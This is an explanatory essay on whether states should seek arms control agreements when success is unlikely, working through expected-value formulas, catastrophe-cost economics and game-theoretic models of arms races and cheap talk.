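# Whether to seek an international agreement when success is unlikely and the other side's intentions are uncertain

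## What is being decided, and the odds at which trying breaks even

In arms control, states agree to limit their weapons, often with states they may have to fight. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines it to include any agreement that regulates part of a state's military capability, such as the number, location or readiness of its weapons. Much of the writing on the subject is about what a good agreement would contain, or how to check that the parties keep it. An earlier question is whether to seek an agreement at all when talks will probably fail and the other side's intentions are uncertain. Tools for answering it come from decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

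Bargaining with a rival over arms is old, but the standard account of why it can make sense dates from around 1960. Through the 1950s, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, most people who cared about disarmament thought either that it had to wait until the superpowers' quarrel cooled or that it would cool the quarrel by itself. Few of them saw it as a part of military policy. The economist Thomas Schelling and his younger colleague Morton Halperin did, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition is still the most widely used one, according to Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They called arms control an enlargement of military strategy, and they rested it on the observation that a state's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides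 want to avoid a war that neither of them wants. Both would like the arms competition to cost less and to carry less risk, and if war comes anyway, both have an interest in keeping down its scope and violence. Those are the aims of arms control in the classic sense, and they are also what makes an agreement worth anything. (In practice, Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, says, the first aim came to overshadow the other two.)

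Krepon also cites a little-remembered definition from the same years. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding volumes, wrote that the goal is to reduce the hazards of present armament policies by more than the risk that the control measures themselves introduce. This is the more useful of the two definitions for deciding whether to seek an agreement, because it subtracts the risk that control measures add from the hazards they reduce.

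### What an attempt can lead to

An attempt is a serious effort to reach an agreement, including the offers, the talks and any restraint that goes with them. It need not aim at a treaty. Schelling and Halperin allowed for tacit arrangements and unilateral initiatives as well as negotiated agreements (Arms Control Wonk, *Heroes of Arms Control*, 2019).

Success means a working agreement, one that the parties reach, largely keep, and would have behaved differently without. Any other outcome is a failure, but some failures do much more harm than others. The least harmful is reaching no deal. Larsen's examples are American proposals made after 1945, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and the Open Skies plan for mutual aerial inspection. These led to long negotiations but no tangible results, mainly because the Soviet Union objected to the verification that Western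 governments thought essential. A broken deal is worse, because one side signs and then cheats while the other holds back. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) notes that Germany and Japan did this with the naval limits set between the world wars.

A deal is hollow if everybody keeps it because it forbids nothing that anybody wanted to do. Such a deal does no direct harm, but it is easy to mistake for a success. A deal can also be hollow for one party and real for another. Larsen says that before the United States joined the global bans on chemical and biological weapons, it had concluded that keeping such weapons would not make it safer even if other states still had them. By that account, the bans changed little about what the United States would have done, and it benefited from their effect on other states.

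### Two kinds of rival

How an attempt turns out depends heavily on what the rival wants. Analysts usually simplify by assuming that a state is one of two types. A conditional cooperator prefers mutual restraint to everything else but will arm if it expects its rival to arm. An exploiter prefers to arm whatever its rival does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, call this set-up canonical and name the types "normal" and "bad". They measure a state's trust in its rival by the probability it assigns to the rival being a conditional cooperator.

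Payoff tables make the difference precise. Each number is what an outcome is worth to the state choosing the row. For a conditional cooperator:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Each player's best outcome is mutual cooperation, and its worst is cooperating alone. In the simplest version, the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Here a player does slightly better by arming alone than when both arm, a variation that the philosopher Brian Skyrms also calls a stag hunt in *The Stag Hunt*.

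For an exploiter, only one number changes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 5 | 2 |

If the 3 is raised to 5, a state does better by arming whatever the other does. Two states with these preferences are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both arm and get 2 even though both would prefer the 4 from mutual restraint.

So the types differ only in how they rank mutual restraint against an unanswered lead in arms. A state can fail to make that comparison even about itself. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case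 in which neither did, the top left cell of the table, and without it we cannot tell which game Britain was playing.

A conditional cooperator's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Let p be that probability. Using the payoffs in the table, the expected value of holding back is 4p, and the expected value of arming is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only when p is above two thirds. With these payoffs, a state that is 60 percent sure of its rival's restraint should still arm, even though it most wants both sides to hold back. A state that thinks there is a 30 percent chance of facing a conditional cooperator should certainly not disarm on trust alone.

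Seeking an agreement is a different bet, though, because the rival has to respond before the state commits itself to much. Many exploiters will refuse, and some of those that sign and cheat will be found out. Working out whether the bet is worth making takes a longer calculation.

### The formula

The calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of gaining 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard advice to "choose the act with the highest expected utility", where utility measures how strongly one prefers an outcome. Here, the choice depends on the difference in expected utility between trying and not trying.

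An attempt can end in a working agreement only if the rival is a conditional cooperator, which has probability q. Talks with a conditional cooperator can still collapse over the terms, over domestic politics or because it does not trust the state it is negotiating with. If such talks succeed with probability s, the overall chance of success is q·s. If V is the value of a working agreement compared with carrying on as before, the possibility of success adds q·s·V to the expected value of trying.

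The dangerous part depends on the chance that the rival is an exploiter, which is 1 − q. Many exploiters will refuse to sign anything. Others will sign to restrain the other side while they keep arming, and Maurer warns that states often use arms control talks to pursue competitive agendas. Let d be the chance that an exploiter signs intending to cheat. Monitoring is any means of detecting whether a party keeps to an agreement, from satellites to inspectors. Let m be the chance that monitoring catches the cheating early enough for the state to rearm before the rival's lead matters. If it does not, the state suffers a loss L. The dangerous part therefore subtracts (1 − q)·d·(1 − m)·L.

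In the payoff tables, V is what a state gains by moving from mutual arming to mutual restraint, and L is what it loses by moving from mutual arming to being the only one to show restraint. The two are equal in those tables, but the formula lets them differ. L in particular varies from state to state, and even people within one government can disagree about it. Jervis, who thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, observes that a state that can withstand being cheated can more easily trust others. He mentions the American quarrel over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The two sides could have disagreed about what to do even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

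Last, there is the cost of trying, C, which the state pays whatever happens. It covers the diplomatic effort, the political capital and any restraint during the talks. Put together:

Value of trying over not trying = q·s·V − (1 − q)·d·(1 − m)·L − C

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 0.3, s is 0.2, V is 100, d is 0.3, m is 0.5, L is 40 and C is 1. The rival is then probably an exploiter, and talks would probably fail even if it were not.

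The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. In another 24 percent of cases the rival is a conditional cooperator but the talks fail anyway. In 49 percent it is an exploiter and does not sign. In the remaining 21 percent an exploiter signs and cheats, and monitoring catches half of those cases in time. The state is therefore nearly twice as likely to suffer undetected cheating (10.5 percent) as to get what it wanted. Trying is still slightly worthwhile, because success gains two and a half times as much as undetected cheating loses. The expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 4.2, which leaves +0.8 after subtracting 1 for the attempt itself.

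The margin is thin, as small changes show:

| | q·s·V | (1 − q)·d·(1 − m)·L | C | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 6 | 4.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Weaker monitoring (m = 0.2) | 6 | 6.72 | 1 | −1.72 |
| More suspect rival (q = 0.2) | 4 | 4.8 | 1 | −1.8 |
| No exploiter signs (d = 0) | 6 | 0 | 1 | +5 |

In the second row, the chance of success is still 6 percent, but trying is now a mistake. The chance of success therefore cannot settle the decision alone. It has to be compared with the break-even probability, the chance of success at which trying and not trying have equal expected value. If q stays fixed, the break-even probability is the sum of the expected loss and the cost, divided by V. With the starting numbers it is 5.2 percent, so a 6 percent chance is high enough to justify trying. With the weaker monitoring it is 7.72 percent, so the same chance is too low. If no exploiter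 would ever sign, it would be 1 percent.

The third row shows that a lower q weakens the case for trying in two ways, by making success less likely and deception more likely. With the other numbers at their starting values, trying breaks even when q is about 0.27. A government is very unlikely to be able to tell a rival with a 27 percent chance of being a conditional cooperator from one with a 30 percent chance, so the sign of a balance this close to zero means very little.

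### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is anything the state learns by trying, such as what a rival's response to an offer may indicate about its type. The formula also leaves out the less visible losses from a failed attempt, unless somebody estimates them and adds them to C.

The formula also treats the rival's type as fixed. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that sincerely supports an agreement today may have a government that resents it in ten years. But the formula is too pessimistic in assuming that nothing good can come of dealing with an exploiter. The argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is conclusive only if the players meet once. When they expect to go on dealing with each other, cooperation can benefit even players with these preferences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarize a basic lesson of the literature on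 repeated games, which is that whether cooperation lasts depends partly on how precise the monitoring is. Better monitoring might therefore not only limit the damage from cheating but also persuade some exploiters to comply and others not to sign. Because the formula holds d fixed as m changes, it probably understates the value of monitoring.

There are more general doubts. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, introducing the game-theoretic approach in *International Relations Theory*, grants that the assumption of rational states is clearly false as a description, though it may be close enough in some contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists aversion to risk and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to the rule of maximising expected value. Imprecise probabilities are a problem here because nobody has a precise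 value for q. It may be best to use the formula to find out what two people disagree about when one wants to open talks and the other does not.

Those who argue from the stakes say that if V is large enough, because an agreement would prevent a terrible war or arms race, trying is worthwhile even when q·s is very small. Those who argue from mistrust think that q is higher than it looks, because frightened and aggressive states arm in much the same way, and that talks can raise s. Those who put verification ahead of trust want to raise m so that less depends on q. Critics of failed attempts reply that advocates of trying underestimate C, d (an exploiter's readiness to sign) and L (the damage an exploiter can do after signing).

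## The case from the stakes: why a small chance may be enough

The argument from the stakes rests on V, the value of a working agreement, which is very large when the agreement would make nuclear war or another global disaster less likely. The best material for this argument comes from economists and lawyers who have worked out how much governments should pay to make catastrophes less likely. They mostly considered asteroids, climate change and pandemics, which have no intentions, so their results need adapting before anyone applies them to a rival state.

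### Putting a price on a catastrophe

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) about asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner thinks all four deserve more thought and more response than they get, and that simple cost-benefit analysis can assess them. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily treated this figure as absurd because nobody can price extinction. If one accepts the figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 million.

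Nobody knows the probability of most of these events, so Posner also worked backwards from spending to probability, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Dividing what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost gives roughly the probability that would justify the spending. A government that spends $60 million a year to prevent a $600 trillion loss is acting as though the annual risk were one in ten million. (This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it would remove only a tenth, the implied probability is ten times higher.) Anyone who thinks the true risk is higher than the implied probability should want to spend more. The break-even probability for an attempt at agreement is calculated the same way, as cost divided by V, as long as there is no danger of exploitation.

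Even if we work backwards to find how large a risk would justify acting, someone still has to judge how large the risk is. Posner's figures for the accelerator gave a one-in-ten-million chance of killing six billion people, or about 600 expected deaths. A worried writer for The Harvard Crimson took this to the university's high-energy physicists, who unanimously rejected it. If the right probability is zero, the expected deaths are also zero, however many people the accident would kill.

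Posner's $600 trillion is only about $100,000 for each person then alive, which is low by the standards of American regulators. They base their figures on what people will pay to avoid small risks, as shown, for example, by the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, currently gives it as $14.2 million.

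In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard to global catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least five billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for artificial intelligence, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

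They then propose a programme of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and, they claim, reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the official range at the time, and discount the total at 7 percent a year, as though all the money were spent at once and all the benefits arrived ten years later. The benefits are still worth $646 billion. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's central value for a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

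The programme would be worth its cost even if only people alive today counted. They would receive about 80 percent of the American life-years saved, and their share of the $646 billion, about $517 billion, is more than the programme would cost. Many other arguments for preventing catastrophes depend on the enormous number of future lives at stake, and a government whose voters do not share that concern can ignore those arguments. But a government that cares only about its present citizens, and already uses these methods to regulate roads and pollution, has no obvious reason to reject the conclusion here.

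The figure of 0.1 points is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge set of worlds, each consistent with the evidence about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be one, but they don't derive it from anything. The programme also includes several agreements with rivals. Its proposals include reviving the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, bringing the nuclear test ban into force, restoring limits on Iran's nuclear activity and stepping up diplomacy with Russia and China. Shulman and Thornley expect all the nuclear items together to cost no more than $10 billion over the decade, and they concede in a footnote that experts disagree about the likely effects. Some experts think negotiating with a rival could increase the risk of catastrophe, whereas the worst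 likely result of spending on vaccines or laboratory safety is wasted money.

### How much the worst cases count

A single figure for the harm of a catastrophe leaves out the wide range of possible outcomes, the worst of which can account for most of the expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2008) derived an extreme case of this, which he named the dismal theorem, in which the expected loss from certain catastrophes has no upper limit.

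The theorem depends on how quickly probabilities shrink as damages grow. A one-in-100 chance of losing 100 adds 1 to the expected loss. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, the next losses add 0.1 and 0.01, and the total never reaches 1.2. But if a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely, each step adds another 1 and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly.

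Weitzman expects fat tails because nobody knows how variable the world is. Someone who knew might be able to treat extreme outcomes as practically impossible, but scientists estimate the variability from a limited record and may have underestimated it. Averaging over its possible values makes extremes more likely, and further observations do not entirely remove the effect. The argument also depends on risk aversion. If each further loss of consumption hurts more than the last, without limit as consumption approaches zero, the small chance of ruin outweighs everything else. Weitzman illustrated the point with warming of 10°C to 20°C, at probabilities falling from about 5 percent to about 1 percent.

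Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on people's preferences. The expected loss is finite if the tail is somewhat thinner or if the possible loss has a limit. The conditions are also strange because a person facing a loss with no limit would give up almost everything to avoid the remotest chance of ruin, which nobody does. Weitzman (2011) himself wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its mathematics.

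In its strict form, the theorem would not help anyone decide whether to negotiate. If carrying on as before has an infinite expected loss, and a failed attempt might also lead to an unlimited catastrophe, then both options have infinite expected losses, and the difference between them is undefined.

The simpler idea still holds, and it does raise V. Shulman and Thornley cite the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Shulman's own estimate is lower, though still in the billions, and some scientists doubt that the smoke would have such severe effects. But someone who gives Rodriguez's estimate only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise expects no famine, should still count 550 million expected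 deaths from hunger. Valuing an agreement only by the war they think most likely would leave out those deaths.

### High stakes and weak remedies

This does not mean that everything that might help is worth doing. The economist Charles Jones, whose results are among the most dramatic in this literature, also specifies when the right amount to spend is zero.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

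In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best division is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety it could buy. This condition can be rearranged as

Share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is about 180 times a person's annual consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

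That calculation was deliberately cautious. In the full model's baseline, the risk is still 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. He gives future generations no weight in these results.

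In 33.1 percent of the simulations, though, the best amount was nothing. This happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of income. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount would fall from nearly a sixth of income to nothing. It would also be nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Jones does not claim to know which case is real, and he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

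Even remedies that work may not be worth buying together. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that are certain to happen at some future date and will each halve consumption. If there were only one, people would sacrifice up to 33 percent of their consumption to avert it. When both are coming, they would sacrifice up to 40 percent to avert either one, because a loss hurts more when people are already going to be poorer. But they would sacrifice only 60 percent to avert both, less than the 80 percent they would give up if the two figures simply added.

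Now suppose that averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Taken separately, both projects pass the test, because 35 is less than 40. But once society has paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33 percent of what remains and still costs 35, so society should avert exactly one. Many small projects can add up to the same problem. If there is a long list of disasters, each costing 1.5 percent of consumption to avert and worth 2 percent, society should stop after averting 17, or after six if it is more risk-averse.

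This hardly matters for the cost of the diplomacy itself, which is a negligible part of national income. Martin and Pindyck's more relevant point is that a policy against one catastrophe may change the likelihood of another. In their example, measures against nuclear terrorism also make bioterrorism less likely, but an attempt to reach an agreement with a rival could make another catastrophe more likely.

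### From a spending programme to an attempt

A vaccine programme acts on the risk directly. An attempt does so only if it leads to an agreement that would not otherwise have happened, and only if that agreement makes the catastrophe less likely. So its benefit is a product:

Benefit of trying = harm of the catastrophe × risk removed by a working agreement × rise in the chance of agreement

V is the harm times the risk removed. The rise in the chance of agreement replaces q·s, the chance of success, because using q·s meant treating every agreement as the result of trying. Sometimes an agreement could come about anyway, perhaps because the rival proposes it or a third country brokers it, so an attempt should get credit only for how much it raises the chance of one. Multiplying in this way is legitimate even for very large losses, provided the benefit is measured in welfare. Martin and Pindyck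 show that, on that measure, removing a tenth of a risk brings exactly a tenth of the benefit of removing all of it.

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States has a 2 percent chance of happening over some period, and a working agreement would cut this to 1 percent. Seeking such an agreement would raise the chance of getting one from 2 percent to 7 percent, so the attempt would still very likely fail.

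If nobody seeks an agreement, the overall risk of catastrophe is 0.98 × 2 percent plus 0.02 × 1 percent, or 1.98 percent. If somebody does, it is 0.93 × 2 percent plus 0.07 × 1 percent, or 1.93 percent, which is 0.05 percentage points lower. In Shulman and Thornley's framing, the attempt produces an agreement that would not otherwise exist in one world out of 20, and the agreement prevents the catastrophe in one out of a hundred of those worlds, or one world in 2,000 overall.

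For 335 million people, one chance in 2,000 equals 167,500 lives in expectation. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $2.4 trillion, or $7,100 for every American. Discounting for ten years at 7 percent cuts this roughly in half, to $1.2 trillion. If the catastrophe would kill only five ninths of the population, Shulman and Thornley's minimum, the figure falls to about $670 billion.

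No diplomatic budget comes near these amounts. Even if the attempt cost $10 billion, as much as Shulman and Thornley allow for all their measures against nuclear risk over a decade, the undiscounted benefit would be about 240 times the cost. Under Posner's inverse method, an attempt at that price breaks even if it raises the chance of agreement by about 1 in 4,800. A 7 percent chance of success is therefore no reason to reject talks on price alone, though it may matter to other objections.

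The conclusion also holds even if the invented numbers are wrong by a lot. The table shows the results as those numbers become less favourable. Its last column shows how much the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe would have to rise to cancel the benefit.

| Risk removed by agreement | Rise in chance of agreement | Value of trying | Added risk that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 points | $2.4 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
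| 1 point | 0.5 points | $238 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 points | 0.5 points | $24 billion | 1 in 200,000 |

In the bottom row, the agreement does a tenth as much good and trying raises the chance of reaching it by a tenth as much, yet the attempt would be worth more than twice its $10 billion cost. Some philosophers and decision theorists doubt that anyone should act on probabilities this small, but the top row does not depend on such small ones.

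### Where larger stakes stop helping

The last column of the table is much less favorable to seeking an agreement. Suppose the state delays a weapon during talks, and the delay makes the rival slightly more willing to start a war. If that war would be as deadly as the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent, then in the original case, an increase of 0.05 percentage points (one in 2,000) in the probability of war cancels the whole $2.4 trillion. No government can measure a change that small. In the bottom row, an increase of one in 200,000 would be enough.

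Appealing to even larger stakes does not help, because the harm is now on both sides of the calculation:

Net value = harm × (risk removed × rise in chance of agreement − risk added elsewhere) − cost in money

When the harm is enormous, the cost in money hardly matters, so the term in brackets determines whether the result is positive or negative. Making the catastrophe ten times worse multiplies that term by ten but doesn't change its sign.

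The same thing happens in the earlier worked example, where V was 100 and L, the loss from being cheated without finding out in time, was 40. Doubling both raises the balance from +0.8 to +2.6. With weaker monitoring, the balance was already negative, and doubling both lowers it from −1.72 to −2.44.

The argument from the stakes is strongest when V can grow without L growing too. That is most plausible for dangers that both sides share and neither can exploit, such as a false alarm at a missile-warning centre or the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory. A state gains very little by cheating on an agreement about false alarms. But if the danger is that the rival will get a decisive weapon first, whatever makes the agreement valuable also makes it dangerous to be the only one keeping it. The worked example starts with a 6 percent chance of success and a 10.5 percent chance of undetected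 cheating. At those probabilities, leaving aside the fixed cost of trying, an attempt is worthwhile only if L is less than 57 percent of V.

Two officials could agree on how terrible the catastrophe would be, and on the odds of preventing it through an international agreement, and still disagree about whether to open talks. Their dispute would be about whether the offers, delays and concessions of an attempt add more danger than the small chance of an agreement removes.

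## The case from mistrust: how talks can prevent an arms race neither side wants

Offers and talks can also remove danger, even if they never lead to a treaty. If two states are arming mainly because each fears that the other will, reassurance might persuade both to stop, and it is easy to offer. But an exploiter can offer the same reassurance as a conditional cooperator. Anyone who argues for talks on these grounds has to explain how states that both want restraint end up in an arms race, and why words would help them escape it.

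Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow in this way between two rational people, as each took account of the other's fear. He called this a "multiplier" effect.

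In Schelling's first model, fear either made no difference or made war certain. It didn't build up as each side reacted to the other's fear. Each side valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5, and each had some known chance of attacking irrationally. When that chance was 20 percent on both sides, holding back was still worth more than attacking, 0.64 against 0.4. When it was 80 percent, both would attack. Schelling did get a multiplier effect from a later model, in which each side could make its warning system more sensitive but would then get more false alarms. He pointed out that the richer side might benefit from paying to improve its rival's system.

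Jervis describes a slower form of the trap, the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a person's windows alarm only criminals, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a fleet before 1914, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The British often forgot that their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

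Jervis thought such spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. If both sides knew they were in a stag hunt, rational leaders would presumably hold back.

### How one exploiter in a hundred can start an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that rational leaders can be trapped even when exploiters are extremely rare. Two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building costs c. A state that builds alone also gains g from its lead, and a state that holds back while its rival builds loses b. (Baliga and Sjöström write µ for g and d for b.)

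| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −b |
| Arm | g − c | −c |

Each state knows its own c but not its rival's. The cost c need not be financial. A leader who badly wants to spend the money on reducing poverty has a high c, and one who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low one. Because c is always smaller than b, any state that was sure its rival would arm would arm too. A state whose c is also smaller than g is an exploiter, and arms whatever it expects its rival to do. Every other state is a conditional cooperator, though some are much readier to arm than others.

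If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability r, it does better by arming when

c < (1 − r)·g + r·b

The right-hand side is the gain from a lead if the rival holds back, plus the loss avoided if it does not, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose b is 100, g is 0.5, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50. One state in a hundred is then an exploiter. The table shows, step by step, how a state that knows this would reason. No time passes between the steps, since each state makes only one decision.

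| Step | Chance that the rival arms | Arming pays if c is below | Share of states that would arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5 | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 7.4 | 15% |
| 5 | 15% | 15.3 | 31% |
| 6 | 31% | 30.9 | 62% |
| 7 | 62% | 61.9 | 100% |

Exploiters arm in any case. The risk of facing one leads states that are almost exploiters to arm too, which brings the share of states that arm to 3 percent. A 3 percent risk of losing 100 is enough to make states with slightly higher costs arm, and so on. By the seventh step, arming is the better choice for any state with a cost below 61.9. No state's cost is above 50, so every state arms. Making exploiters rarer only lengthens the chain. If one state in a million were an exploiter, every state would still arm by the twentieth step.

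The condition that keeps the chain going is what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost is c or less. The condition is that

F(c)·b ≥ c, for every possible c

A state with cost c that expects every type with a lower cost to arm faces an expected loss of F(c)·b if it doesn't arm. If this loss is at least as large as the cost of arming for every type, each type has reason to arm once it expects those with lower costs to do so, up to the most peaceful type. Baliga and Sjöström prove that there is then only one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no state would want to change alone, and that every type arms in it. In the example, F(c)·b is 2c, twice the cost of arming, so the condition holds.

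The contagion fails when too few states have intermediate costs. If nearly all the conditional cooperators had costs between 20 and 50, a 1 percent risk would make arming worthwhile only for costs below 1.5, so almost nobody but the exploiters would arm. In the simple payoff tables for two kinds of rival, where all conditional cooperators have the same preferences, one exploiter in a hundred would likewise change nothing. The danger in Baliga and Sjöström's model requires considerable uncertainty about how strongly a rival prefers restraint. The uncertainty also has to be mutual, because the contagion would not start if everyone could see one state's true preferences.

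This bears on how a government should read its rival's behaviour. In the example 99 states in 100 are conditional cooperators, and all 100 arm. A government that sees its rival building weapons has therefore learned nothing about which kind it faces, and if it was 99 percent confident beforehand, it should still be 99 percent confident. In practice it will probably take the weapons as proof of hostility. That is the best reason to think q, the probability that the rival is a conditional cooperator, is often higher than it looks. (A government that started out at 30 percent would have to stay at 30 percent too.)

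### How words can break the chain

Cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and require no sacrifice to send. Baliga and Sjöström observe that an arms control treaty is cheap talk as long as no world court can enforce it. They add one stage to their game, in which the two states simultaneously announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing whether to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the arms race is as certain as it was without talks if states try to use these messages in the natural way, with low-cost states saying Hawk and the rest saying Dove. A state that said Hawk would reveal that it was inclined to arm, so its rival would arm in self-defence. The state would therefore have done better to say Dove.

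Their solution is odder. The states with the lowest costs, called very tough, say Dove but arm anyway. Those with slightly higher costs, called fairly tough, say Hawk. The rest, called normal, also say Dove. If both sides say Dove, the normal states hold back. If both say Hawk, both hold back too, because only fairly tough states say Hawk, and they are willing to hold back if their rival will. If one says Dove and the other says Hawk, both arm.

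With the numbers used above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that about 7 percent of states are very tough, 11 percent fairly tough and 81 percent normal. The next table gives each strategy's expected payoff for one state from each group.

| | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then arm | Say Dove, hold back if the rival also says Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (c = 0.25) | −0.2 | **+0.2** | −7.2 |
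| Fairly tough (c = 6) | **−5.3** | −5.6 | −7.8 |
| Normal (c = 40) | −35.4 | −39.6 | **−11.7** |

The very tough state in the table is an exploiter. It will arm in any case and only wants its rival not to, which happens 81 percent of the time if it says Dove and 11 percent if it says Hawk. The normal state finds arming so expensive that it accepts some risk of being cheated to avoid it. The fairly tough state is too nervous to take that risk, but it gains very little from a lead. It cares most about matching its rival, and saying Hawk guarantees that.

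All three do better than they would without talks, when everyone arms and each loses its own c. Talks raise the normal state's payoff from −40 to −11.7.

Fear no longer spreads to the normal states because the states that would have passed it on, those with arming costs from 3.6 to 9.3, have all said Hawk. If both states say Dove, each knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, with about an 8 percent chance of the latter. Arming against that risk is worthwhile only for a state whose cost, c, is below 8.5, and every normal state has a cost above 9.3.

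How well this works depends on how many exploiters there are:

| Exploiters | Both hold back | Both arm | One arms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

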